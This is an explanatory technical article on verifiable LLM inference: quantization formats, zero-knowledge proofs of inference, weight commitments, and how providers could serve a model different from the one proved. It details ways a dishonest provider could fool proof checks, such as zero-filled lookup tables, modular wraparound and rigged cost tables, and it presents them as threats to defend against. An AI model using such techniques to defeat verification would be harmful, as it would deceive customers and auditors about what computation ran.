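# Quantization in verifiable inference: checking that the model proved is the model served

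## Number formats, proofs of inference, and three things called "the model"

Verifiable inference is the study of how to check which computation produced an AI model's reply. Inference means running a trained model. Most users of large language models send prompts to a provider, which runs the model on its servers and returns text. Nothing in the text identifies the model that produced it. Under the cryptographic approach, the provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model and later attaches a proof to a reply. The proof is a file that anyone can check against the fingerprint. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype of this kind tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

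A valid proof of inference can mean little to the customer, because a provider can advertise a model by name, publish a proof that it ran, and answer customers with something else. This may be fraud or ordinary engineering. Current proofs cover a version of the model rebuilt in whole-number arithmetic. If that version is too slow for paying customers, the provider can run it for the proof and use a faster one for the replies.

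Providers have an obvious incentive to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that covertly substitute smaller models, or the same model in fewer bits, while keeping the advertised price. Users can rarely detect this because they have no access to the model's internals (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*). *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), which presents an earlier proof system for language models, also raises the concern about smaller models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists several ways to cheat: serving a 4-bit or 8-bit copy of an advertised 16-bit model, skipping layers, truncating the context, or returning a cached answer to a similar earlier request. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto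 and colleagues), which covers image classifiers, also counts buggy serving code as a threat, which can occur without any motive to cheat. How often providers substitute models is a separate question.

### The numbers inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every user. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes from a particular input, mostly by multiplying earlier activations by weights and adding up the products. The last step produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The open model Qwen2.5-32B produces 152,064 of them. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random with probabilities set by the logits. The chosen token is then added to the input and the process repeats. A small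 error in the logits therefore doesn't affect the text until it changes a token, and after that the model is working from different input.

Each of these numbers needs a format. The usual ones are:

| Format | Bits | What it stores | Space for 32.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | sign, 8-bit exponent, 7-bit fraction | 65 GB |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 8 | sign, 4-bit exponent, 3-bit fraction | 32.5 GB |
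| INT8 | 8 | a whole number from −128 to 127 | 32.5 GB |
| INT4 | 4 | a whole number from −8 to 7 | about 16 GB |

BF16 and FP8 are floating-point formats, a binary form of scientific notation. The exponent sets a number's magnitude and the fraction supplies its digits, so representable values are close together near zero and far apart among large numbers. BF16 can represent 128 values from 1 up to but not including 2, and this variant of FP8 can represent eight. The integer formats space their values evenly and have no exponent, so software must keep a separate scale to convert the stored integers back into the numbers they represent.

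Storing weights in fewer bits saves money mainly because they take up less memory. The processor has to read the weights again for each token it generates, and smaller weights take less time to read. They also leave more room for other customers' requests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint describing a proof system, compares BF16 and FP8 versions of Qwen2.5-32B on a single 96 GB graphics processor (GPU). With 32 requests at once, each with a 4,096-token prompt, the BF16 model produced 195.5 tokens per second over the whole run and the FP8 model produced 365.7. Much of the difference arose because the BF16 weights left room for only about 19 of the 32 requests at a time. For a single request, the gain was modest, from 21.0 tokens per second to 25.3. So a busy provider that quietly moves from BF16 to FP8 gets nearly twice the output from the same machine.

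Converting a model's numbers to fewer bits by scaling and rounding is called quantization. In the basic rule, as Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, set it out, a group of numbers x destined for b bits gets the scale

s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

The software divides every number by s, rounds to the nearest integer, and clips any result outside the permitted range. For example, a group might contain three weights, 0.50, −1.27 and 0.031. At 8 bits, s = 1.27/127 = 0.01 and the integers are 50, −127 and 3. Multiplying by s returns 0.50, −1.27 and 0.03, so the only error is 0.001 in the last weight. At 4 bits, s = 1.27/7 ≈ 0.181 and the integers are 3, −7 and 0. The first weight comes back as 0.544, almost 9% too large, and the third comes back as 0. The same happens to any weight smaller in magnitude than half a step, about 0.09 here.

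Clipping changed nothing in this example because the scale came from the largest weight in the group. Activations are harder to scale because their size depends on the input. A scheme can compute the scale from the actual values at run time (dynamic quantization) or fix it in advance from sample texts (static quantization). With a fixed scale of 0.01, an unexpectedly large activation of 2.00 would become 200, and clipping would reduce it to 127, which represents 1.27.

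### Commitments, proofs and zero knowledge

A weight commitment is the fingerprint mentioned above. In the simplest form, the provider runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string, so once the string is public, the provider can't swap in other weights and still match it. Kang and colleagues used this to let a provider keep its weights secret while remaining bound to them. FlashProve took about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and according to Help Net Security, one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

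A commitment fixes a set of numbers but doesn't show where they came from or whether they are any good. Solberg therefore requires the verifier to take the commitment from a public registry, never from the server. If the weights are open, anyone can check the registry's entry by repeating the conversion, but outsiders can't do this for a closed model.

A proof of computation then supports the claim that some set of weights W matches the commitment and that the function F, applied to W and the prompt x, gives the output y. An honest prover can always produce an acceptable proof (completeness), and a cheating one has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted (soundness). The verifier doesn't need the weights or any interaction with the prover, and checking the proof takes far less work than running the model. For a 1,024-token request to FlashProve, the proof is 18.78 MB, and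 an ordinary processor with 24 threads checks it in about 17 seconds.

A proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing about the secret inputs beyond what the public inputs and the output already imply. Not every system has this property. Each Sable proof exposes a small random part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, so he restricts the system to open models. FlashProve hides the weights but leaves the architecture visible, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes.

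Proof systems of this kind work with integers modulo a prime p, which wrap around to zero after p − 1, like hours on a clock. To let the verifier check the computation without redoing it, the prover turns it into equations and the equations into polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so the verifier almost always detects a false equation. This argument needs exact arithmetic in which division by any nonzero number is possible, and the integers modulo a prime provide it.

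Small integers work well in such a system as long as no result outgrows the prime. With p = 101, the product 50 × 3 = 150 becomes 49. This is called a wrap, and it is dangerous because a prover can alter the computation and still pass if an equation holds only modulo p. Sable's prime is a little above 2.1 billion. The sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers is at most about 540 million, well below that limit.

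Floating-point arithmetic is poorly suited to proof systems that use modular arithmetic. To add two floating-point numbers, a chip lines up their exponents, adds the fractions, and rounds the result. Modular arithmetic directly supports only addition and multiplication, so the prover has to justify these steps with extra equations or lookups in a fixed table. Yoon and colleagues estimate that proving one token's pass through one block of a model would take 33.87 hours in floating point and 95.46 seconds with integers. Floating-point results also vary slightly with the hardware and the workload, so there may be no single right answer to prove. For these reasons, developers of proof systems have so far normally quantized the model to integers first. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable, a start-up selling such proofs, lists integer quantization as a temporary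 limitation of its product.

### Three objects and two gaps

A model's name can refer to three different things. The published checkpoint is the set of weights that a developer releases or advertises under that name, usually in BF16. The proven function is the exactly defined integer computation that the proof is about. The served system is the combination of weights, number formats and software that produces the replies users receive. For example, "Llama 4 Maverick" could mean Meta's checkpoint or FlashProve's proven function, an integer program built on a third party's 4-bit release of the weights. It could also mean a served system, such as the FP8 version running in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Anthropic used this setup as its speed baseline.

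The conversion gap is the difference in behaviour between the published checkpoint and the proven function. Yoon and colleagues define a measure for it, the fidelity error:

δ = E[d(M(x), M_Q(x))].

Here M is the original model, M_Q is the quantized one, d measures how far apart two outputs are, and E is the average over prompts x from a chosen distribution. The result depends on the choice of d and of distribution, so a small δ on encyclopedia text does not guarantee a small δ on medical questions. The gap is not always small. On a standard test set of Wikipedia text, Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same greedy token as the BF16 checkpoint at 86.3% of positions.

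The serving gap is the difference in behaviour between the proven function and the served system. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies, generated by ordinary floating-point software, with the integer model's preferred tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that no reply matched at every position. She rightly adds that this shows an incompatibility between two ways of running a model and is no evidence that anyone substituted a different model. The test is also strict, because even if each token independently had a 99% chance of matching, a 200-token reply would match in full only about 13% of the time.

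A valid proof by itself closes neither gap. It leaves the conversion gap open because the claim being proved mentions a commitment, a function, a prompt and an output, but not the published checkpoint. Solberg is explicit that the BF16 model "plays no role" in Sable's statement. A provider could round the weights carelessly to 4 bits, or commit to a much smaller model, and every proof would still verify. Recomputing the commitment from open weights rules out the smaller model, but it does not show that the converted model behaves like the original, because a bad conversion is also reproducible.

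The serving gap arises because a proof covers only the text stated in its claim. The provider can run the integer function, prove that output, and send the customer a different text from the FP8 engine. A customer who compares the reply with the text in the proof will notice the difference. If the two match and the proof covers the whole reply, it doesn't matter which machine produced it. But customers can't make this comparison for replies that come without a proof, and most will, because proofs are slow to generate. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers on Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times the GPU time of FP8 serving. *Maverick* (2026), a preprint on a competing method unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds for a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

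Honest providers also face the serving gap. A floating-point engine drifts from the integer function on long texts and wherever two tokens are nearly tied, and Song notes that the provider then cannot prove the reply it sent. He proposes proving that the floating-point run stayed within rounding error. Solberg proposes serving the integer function itself, and he built software that does so. For Qwen2.5-32B with 32 simultaneous requests, it delivered 212.9 tokens per second, compared with 365.7 for FP8, and the wait until the whole batch had its first token rose from 14.6 to 38.8 seconds. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, a single user got 5 tokens per second. A provider that accepts those speeds eliminates the serving gap, but its customers receive the integer model's replies under the checkpoint's name, so the entire conversion gap remains.

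## Stating which model, at which precision, was promised

A model's name alone doesn't establish whether such a provider has broken a promise, because one name can cover versions at different precisions. A provider could truthfully call Meta's original weights, the 4-bit release behind FlashProve, or the FP8 release from RedHatAI that the preprint *Maverick* cites "Llama 4 Maverick". Even "the original precision" can mislead. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, Moonshot AI's model of that name is natively INT4, so a 4-bit copy may be the published checkpoint.

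### What can change under one name

The format of the weights is only one of several settings. VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* describes a third-party build of a later Moonshot model with 4-bit weights and FP8 activations. The command that starts the model sets the format of the attention cache separately, also to FP8. This cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't recompute them for each new one. The same command keeps another part of the model's running state in BF16 and selects the software that computes attention. An operator could change any of these settings without altering the weight files.

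The precision of the accumulator, the running total in which a processor adds up products, is harder to see from outside. BF16 values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A BF16 accumulator adding up a thousand ones would stop at 256, while a 32-bit floating-point accumulator would reach 1,000. The kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, usually determine this precision, and a routine software update can replace them.

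Two copies of a model with identical weights can also behave differently if they have different chat templates, which turn a conversation into the tokens the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, on using Kimi K2 to call external tools, advises users to take a copy whose template dates from after a particular revision.

None of these changes is dishonest in itself. VESSL AI puts the formats in the name of its release, so a customer who chooses that build knows which formats it uses. A provider that advertises BF16 but quietly runs FP8 has broken its promise, even if the replies are just as good. If the provider never stated a format, a customer who gets bad replies will struggle to show a breach. Disclosure lets the customer test the new version or leave, though it doesn't make the conversion accurate.

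### What an identifier must contain

An adequate identifier fixes everything that can alter the reply. For an ordinary floating-point service, it has to cover:

- the exact weights, by repository revision and file hash, with their scales if they are quantized;
- the formats of the activations, the attention cache and the accumulators;
- the tokenizer, the chat template, any hidden system prompt and any limit on reasoning;
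- the sampling rule, the stopping rule and the maximum lengths of context and output;
- the software version and hardware, or else a permitted deviation from a reference computation.

An integer version needs a more detailed description than the label "INT8", which specifies at most the bit widths. Yoon and colleagues vary five settings when they convert a model: the bit widths of weights and activations, the type of scale, whether the integer range is symmetric around zero, how activation scales are calibrated, and the precision of the lookup tables that replace functions such as the exponential.

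A contract can state all this in words, but a proof system needs it as a short value that software can compare. Sable and FlashProve-Next build that value differently.

Sable uses one hash, the weight commitment, to fix the integer weights and another to fix all other constants, including scales, shifts, biases and lookup table contents. Each proof's statement includes the decoding policy (temperature, maximum length and stop tokens), the prompt, the reply and a random number from the client. Sable derives the sampling seed from the client's number, the prompt, the policy and the weight commitment, so the server can't simply pick a seed that suits it.

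Solberg warns that a server that supplies the second digest also chooses the tables. For example, each layer of Qwen2.5-32B has a feed-forward block that passes some values through the SiLU function and multiplies other values by the results. Sable reads SiLU from a table, which the server could fill with zeros. Every product would then be zero, so the feed-forward blocks would contribute nothing, but the proof would still verify against the correct weights.

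FlashProve-Next puts much more into a single value, the model_id, because its proofs concern the floating-point system that serves customers. The provider commits to the weights as the raw bit strings it deployed, with their scales and the rules for reading them. It also commits to the sequence of operations, the tokenizer, the templates, the hidden prompts, and the sampling and stopping rules.

Two more entries have no counterpart in Sable. The first is a cost table, which assigns a cost to every operation because the proof covers only a random sample of the work, weighted by cost. A provider that could set the costs later could assign almost none to the parts it had skipped, making them unlikely to be sampled. The second is a rounding contract, which limits how far each operation may deviate from its exact result. The proof tests the sampled operations against those limits. For instance,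 storing an ordinary number in BF16 may change it by at most one part in 256, and storing it in FP8 by at most one part in 16.

The provider also publishes a setup proof that the integers used in later proofs are the correct decoding of the deployed bit strings. Song reports that for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, generating this proof takes about an hour on a consumer GPU and checking it takes a minute.

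The model_id doesn't reveal the model's precision to customers. Song includes number formats among the secrets a proof must protect. The setup proof shows that every weight is a valid code in the declared format, but customers don't learn which format that is. A provider could commit to a 4-bit copy at the start, advertise BF16, and produce valid proofs for every reply. The model_id would only stop it from switching to something else later. The provider therefore also has to state the format publicly, and someone with access to the weights has to confirm it.

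### Who publishes the identifier

A fingerprint that comes only from the server is little use, since a server that has switched models can send the new model's fingerprint. It could also send different fingerprints to different customers. Solberg's public registry therefore has to hold both the constants digest and the weight commitment, published when the model is released.

For open weights, an auditor can check both values by running the published conversion program on the BF16 checkpoint. This works only if every machine gets exactly the same result, including in tables of exponentials. Solberg computes the tables in double precision, then recomputes to 60 digits any entry close to a rounding boundary. FlashProve-Next is harder for outsiders to check because it mixes secret random values into its commitments to hide the weights. Even for an open model, an auditor would need those values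 from the provider to recompute the model_id.

Sable's security proof also assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Recomputation confirms this for open weights. Outsiders can't do this for closed models, so Solberg suggests a one-time proof that the weights are in this range, but it would not show where they came from.

A closed model's fingerprint can still tie test results to later replies. An independent evaluator can test the model, collect proofs, and publish the scores with the fingerprint. Customers can then check whether their own replies carry the same fingerprint. Help Net Security notes that an evaluator currently can't confirm that the model it tested is the one being served. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says laboratories would have to publish a fingerprint for every released model. It adds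 that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system. For now, customers mostly depend on what providers choose to disclose.

### What providers disclose

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many competing providers, labels their endpoints by number format. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* lists labels from INT4 to 32-bit floating point, plus "unknown". Customers can restrict a request to chosen formats, but by default it may go to any available provider. The default ranking depends on price, speed, reliability and whether tool calls are well formed. Precision isn't one of these factors, so a quantized endpoint that is faster and cheaper has an advantage.

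Providers supply the labels themselves. The listing format in OpenRouter's *Provider Integration* gives each model one field for quantization and none for the attention cache, the activations or the kernels. OpenRouter has since introduced a more detailed format and calls this one legacy, though existing integrations can keep using it. The older guide describes baseline tests before a model goes live but no check of the declared quantization. A customer who doubts an "fp8" label can do little to check it beyond running statistical tests on the endpoint.

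Moonshot's first tool for checking other companies' deployments, the K2 Vendor Verifier, replays a fixed set of prompts and compares an endpoint's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. Moonshot's standard endpoint called a tool 1,958 times, its Turbo endpoint 1,984 times, and an endpoint run by the provider Fireworks 1,703 times, about 13% fewer than the standard one. All the calls were valid. The counts alone can't show whether the difference came from a number format, a template, a sampling setting or something else.

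Moonshot released a broader successor to its verifier with Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong decoding parameters caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. Moonshot then found that a third-party service scored very differently from its own on one benchmark, and further testing showed that such differences were widespread. The new verifier first checks that an endpoint enforces the required parameters. It then tests images, tool calls and long answers, including a mathematics test that Moonshot uses to catch cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

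Moonshot's tests of Kimi endpoints are more informative than a label because they measure behaviour. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is judging competitors against its own service. A pass shows that an endpoint resembled Moonshot's on those tests at that time.

Public statements about load are harder to use as promises of a specific precision. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", but that statement doesn't specify a number format. A company could serve every customer in FP8 at all hours, consider the quality unchanged, and truthfully say the same.

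### A precision error without deception

Anthropic published that postmortem after three bugs degraded Claude's replies in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer contexts, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the worst hour. Another, a misconfiguration, occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. The third arose from an earlier problem with mixed-precision arithmetic.

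Claude's software computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the vector processors in Google's TPU chips natively use 32-bit floating point. To save time, the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same most probable token then ran at different precisions, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration.

As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose that one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits, 0.4010, and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high. Near 0.4, BF16 values are about 0.002 apart, so 0.4010 rounds to 0.4004 and the most likely token fails the test.

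Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround for temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to two other models. It switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits.

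The account comes from Anthropic itself, but it includes code that reproduces the precision mismatch, and nothing in it suggests that Anthropic was trying to save money by serving a worse model. The fault was in token selection, so a commitment to the weights alone would have matched throughout. If the identifier had also fixed the sampling rule, an auditor could have checked the chosen tokens against it. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a customer relying on ordinary benchmarks could easily have missed it too.

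### A specification for a contract

The specification below is for a provider that promises to serve Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with number formats from Solberg. The parties fill in the items marked "at signing".

| Item | What the provider promises |
|---|---|
| Published checkpoint | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in BF16; repository revision and file hashes at signing |
| Conversion | Sable's published conversion program; version at signing |
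| Weights | Integers from −127 to 127, with power-of-two scales per output column or per tensor |
| Activations | Integers from −127 to 127 entering each weight multiplication, with a power-of-two scale chosen per token at run time; 24-bit integers between layers |
| Attention | 8-bit queries, keys and values before position encoding, with fixed scales per head |
| Accumulators | Exact integer sums, with rounding only after each sum; attention sums round once per block of 4,096 positions |
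| Other functions | The lookup tables fixed by the constants digest |
| Input | The customer tokenizes the text and receives the full token sequence, including any system prompt; tokenizer and template revisions at signing |
| Decoding | Greedy, with ties going to the token with the lower index; maximum length and stop tokens at signing |
| Software and hardware | Any that reproduce the integer function bit for bit |
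| Identifier | Weight commitment and constants digest from a public registry; the auditor recomputes both before signing |
| Accuracy | Measured differences from the BF16 checkpoint on named test sets |
| Changes | A new identifier and notice to the customer before any change; no other version answers under this name |

A provider serving the FP8 version through vLLM would have to fill in several rows differently, naming the FP8 release, the cache format, the vLLM version and the GPU model. Since floating-point results can vary between machines and workloads, the provider couldn't promise the same output on all hardware, so the contract would need an agreed limit on the deviation.

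## How a floating-point model becomes the integer function that is proved

A conversion program produces the weights, scales and lookup tables in that specification. Solberg's program converts the BF16 checkpoint of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to an integer version in under four minutes on one GPU. The integer version uses only whole numbers, and each operation has exactly one correct result.

### A dot product in integers

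Most of a language model's work consists of sums of activations times weights, called dot products. In the earlier example, the weights 0.50, −1.27 and 0.031 became 50, −127 and 3 with a scale of 0.01. Suppose the matching activations are 1.20, 0.35 and −2.54. At 8 bits their scale is 2.54/127 = 0.02, and they become 60, 18 and −127 (0.35/0.02 is 17.5, which rounds up). The integer dot product is

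50 × 60 + (−127) × 18 + 3 × (−127) = 3,000 − 2,286 − 381 = 333.

Each unit is worth 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 333 represents 0.0666. The true answer is 0.0768, so the integer result is 13% too small.

Rounding changed no input by more than about 3%, but the relative error in the total is large because the positive and negative products almost cancel. The three true products are 0.600, −0.4445 and −0.0787. Rounding 0.35 up to 0.36 moved their total by −0.0127, and rounding 0.031 down to 0.03 moved it by +0.0025. The net error of −0.0102 is less than 1% of the sum of the products' magnitudes, 1.12, but 13% of their actual total, 0.0768. Real dot products in this model have thousands of terms, and their rounding errors partly cancel too, but a result near zero can still have a large relative error.

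The integer multiplications and additions introduced no error. Floating-point hardware may round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the terms. The integer sum is 333 in any order, and a proof needs a single answer.

Sable only allows scales that are powers of two, because rescaling then means shifting binary digits. The smallest that fit here are 1/32 for the activations and 1/64 for the weights. The activations become 38, 11 and −81, the weights become 32, −81 and 2, and the dot product is 163. Each unit of the dot product is worth 1/2,048, so the result is 0.0796, which is 3.7% too large. The error is smaller than before only by chance, since the steps are coarser.

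The terms of a sum must also have the same scale so that the program can add the integers directly. Sable therefore uses one scale for each row of activations (the values for one token), and either one for each output column of a weight matrix or one for the whole matrix.

### Preparing the checkpoint

A single very large activation forces a coarse scale on its whole row. To reduce this problem, the conversion program first rotates the model's internal coordinates with a random orthogonal matrix, which changes the direction of vectors but not their length. For example, one rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), so the scale can be half as large. The program builds compensating rotations into the weights, which leaves the floating-point function unchanged. The technique comes from QuaRot, an earlier quantization method.

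The program then rounds the weights to 8 bits and fixes the scales that won't adapt at run time. It sets these scales from the largest values that occur while the model runs on 1,024 tokens of English technical text from an early specification of Sable. It also tests every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a prompt, because some tokens produce far larger activations there. For Qwen2.5-32B, this second test changed nothing. A final adjustment changed the scales of 134 of the 458,752 columns that produce queries, keys and values.

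The conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic. Two runs gave identical models, but Solberg warns that other hardware may occasionally round a tie differently. Changing even one weight changes the commitment, so an auditor who repeats the conversion on a different GPU could get a mismatch even if nobody cheated.

### One layer, step by step

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers. Each token's residual stream, a row of 5,120 numbers, passes through all the layers, and each layer adds its results to it. Sable stores these numbers as 24-bit integers with 10 binary digits after the point. This format can represent values from −8,192 to just under 8,192 in steps of 1/1,024.

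**Normalization.** A layer begins by reducing the row to 8-bit integers and applying RMSNorm, which divides every value by the root mean square of the row. This takes an inverse square root, which Sable reads from a table. The sum of squares can reach about 83 million, so Sable first multiplies or divides it by a power of four to bring it into the range 16,384 to 65,535. The table then needs only 49,152 entries.

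For example, suppose the sum of squares is 1,000,000. Dividing by 16 gives 62,500, whose square root is 250. The table entry is 127 × 2^15 / 250, or 16,646 after rounding. A value of 100 in the row becomes 100 × 16,646 / 2^15, which rounds to 51. The next rescaling step takes care of the remaining factor of 4, the square root of 16. The result represents 51/(127 × 4) = 0.1004, and the exact value of 100/√1,000,000 is 0.1. (RMSNorm also involves a constant factor, which the conversion handles separately.)

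**Matrix products and rescaling.** The layer multiplies the normalized row by weight matrices to get queries, keys and values, the inputs to attention. Sable adds up each dot product exactly, then shifts and rounds it once to 8 bits, clipping anything beyond ±127. Results that return to the residual stream keep more digits. In the example, the integer 163 is in units of 1/2,048, so converting it to units of 1/1,024 halves it to 81.5, which rounds up to 82. This changes the value it represents from 0.0796 to 0.0801, slightly further from the true 0.0768.

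To compute attention, Sable rotates the queries and keys according to each token's position, using fixed integer sines and cosines. It then scores the current token and each earlier one by the dot product of that token's key with the current query. Softmax turns these scores into shares by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of the exponentials. To do this with integers, Sable subtracts each score from the highest one and looks up 1,024 × e^(−gap), rounded to an integer, in a table. Gaps of 0, 1 and 2 give 1,024, 377 and 139, whose shares of their total are within 0.04 percentage points of the exact softmax. Sable looks up the reciprocal of the total in a second table, so it doesn't need to divide.

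The table is less accurate for small shares, because the entry for any gap above about 7.6 rounds to zero. Suppose one token scores 8 higher than each of a thousand others. Exact softmax gives the thousand tokens 25% of the attention between them, but Sable gives them none. The case is contrived, but the error occurs even though every table entry is correctly rounded.

Attention runs in 40 parallel heads per layer, which all share one exponential table. This requires the product of the query scale and the key scale to be the same in every head, so the head with the widest range determines the product for the rest. In the other heads, that product can be split between the query and key scales in different ways. Solberg found that one such split left the keys using only about 2 of their 8 bits in most layers of the newer Qwen3 models. For those models, the program now picks the split that minimizes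 rounding noise in the scores.

The feed-forward block, the second half of the layer, normalizes the row again and multiplies it by two weight matrices. This gives the two sets of values used in the SiLU step described earlier. Sable reduces the products from that step to 8 bits, multiplies them by a third matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

**Choosing a token.** After the last layer, Sable computes logits in steps of 1/256. Greedy decoding only compares them. For sampling, a table gives each token an integer weight of 4,096 × e^(−gap/T), where gap is how far the token's logit is below the highest one and T is the temperature. At T = 1, three tokens with gaps of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 4,096, 1,507 and 554, totaling 6,157. If the seed yields a number 70% of the way through its range, Sable multiplies 6,157 by 0.7 and rounds down to 4,309. The second token covers 4,096 to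 5,602, so the model outputs that token. Sable can never choose a token whose probability is below about 1/8,192 of the most likely token's, because its weight rounds to zero, although the original model occasionally could.

### How a proof checks rounding and tables

Proof systems have no rounding operation, so the prover supplies the rounded result and the proof checks it. To show that c is A/2^k rounded to the nearest integer, the prover shows that

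0 ≤ A + 2^(k−1) − 2^k · c < 2^k.

With A = 163 and k = 1, the middle expression is 164 − 2c, which must be 0 or 1. The correct answer, 82, gives 0, while 81 gives 2 and fails. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) checks square roots in a similar way, testing r² ≤ n < (r+1)² to confirm that r is the root of n, rounded down.

The range check can be a table lookup, in which the prover shows that the number appears in a list from 0 to 2^k − 1. For a function such as SiLU, the prover shows that the input and output appear together in one row of a table. Sable combines all its fixed lists into one table with 2^26 rows, about 67 million.

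The verifier doesn't search the table. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, an early proof system for language models, use an identity between fractions. Suppose the prover looked up 3, 3 and 5 in a table containing 3, 4 and 5. Then

1/(X+3) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+5) = 2/(X+3) + 0/(X+4) + 1/(X+5),

where the numerators on the right count how often each entry was used. If the prover had used 7, the left side would contain 1/(X+7), and no choice of counts could match it. The verifier tests the identity at a random value of X, where a false one almost certainly fails.

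Each extra bit of input doubles the size of a lookup table, so a 24-bit input needs 16.8 million rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that splits wide inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. Exponentials suit this method because e^(−a−b) = e^(−a) × e^(−b). zkLLM splits its softmax inputs into digits, looks up each digit in its own table, and multiplies the results. Three 8-bit digits need 768 rows in total. Sable instead uses one exponential table with 8.4 million entries, so it rounds each exponential only once.

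### When an equation holds only modulo the prime

Sable's prime is p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1 = 2,130,706,433. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit values stays below 2^29, well under p, and the longest sum in the model's linear layers has only 27,648 terms. With signed 16-bit values, the largest positive value squared is about 1.07 billion, so adding two such products would exceed p.

The prime also affects how Sable computes attention. An attention weight can be as large as 1,024 and a value as large as 127, so a sum over 4,096 positions can almost reach 2^29. Sable therefore splits longer contexts into blocks of 4,096 positions and rounds each block's total, which the original model does not do.

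The proof must check that results are small, even if honest results always are, because a dishonest prover can supply any numbers. Suppose the proof uses arithmetic modulo the small prime 101 and checks the division 20/4. For a claimed quotient c, the rounding check requires 20 + 2 − 4c to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 modulo 101. The true quotient, 5, gives 2. But c = 81 gives −302, which is 1 modulo 101, so it also passes, as do 30 and 56. If the proof also checks that c lies between 0 and 25, all three false answers fail.

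When a row's sum of squares is small, normalization multiplies it by a power of two to bring it into the table's range. In Solberg's example, which uses the real prime p, multiplying 130,050 by 2^14 gives p + 32,767, which is 32,767 modulo p, a valid table input. An honest prover would divide 130,050 by 4 and get 32,512. The two table entries are almost the same, but the powers of two differ by a factor of 2^16, or 256 after the square root. Without another check, a cheating prover could make the normalized row about 256 times too large. Sable prevents this by permitting the multiplication only for sums below 2^16.

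Another rounding step lacked such a limit during development, and a randomized search found false values that could have passed. Sable's tests now include them. Auditors should look for this kind of mistake in any proof system, because neither a strong hash function nor a correct weight commitment protects against it. Solberg has written a mathematical proof that Sable's equations can't wrap. He says Anthropic used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the security of FlashProve's protocol, but has only tested the programs that implement it.

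The number of lookups can also wrap around modulo p. If a prover uses an illegal value exactly p times, its fractions add up to, for example, p/(X+7), which is zero modulo p, so the illegal value disappears from the identity. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable therefore splits them into groups of at most 2^30 and checks each group separately.

### Fixed scales and scales chosen at run time

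Yoon and colleagues call a quantization scheme statically compilable if its arithmetic operations, public constants and lookup tables are the same for every prompt. The activations can still vary, but the rules for representing and checking them stay fixed, so a developer can write the equations before seeing any prompt. Yoon and colleagues warn that computing new scales while the model runs can make proofs require much more computation.

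Sable nevertheless sets many activation scales at run time. Its fixed rule is to use the smallest allowed power of two at which the whole row fits into 8 bits. The equations, constants and tables don't change, so Sable arguably still meets the definition, but the proof also has to check the scale.

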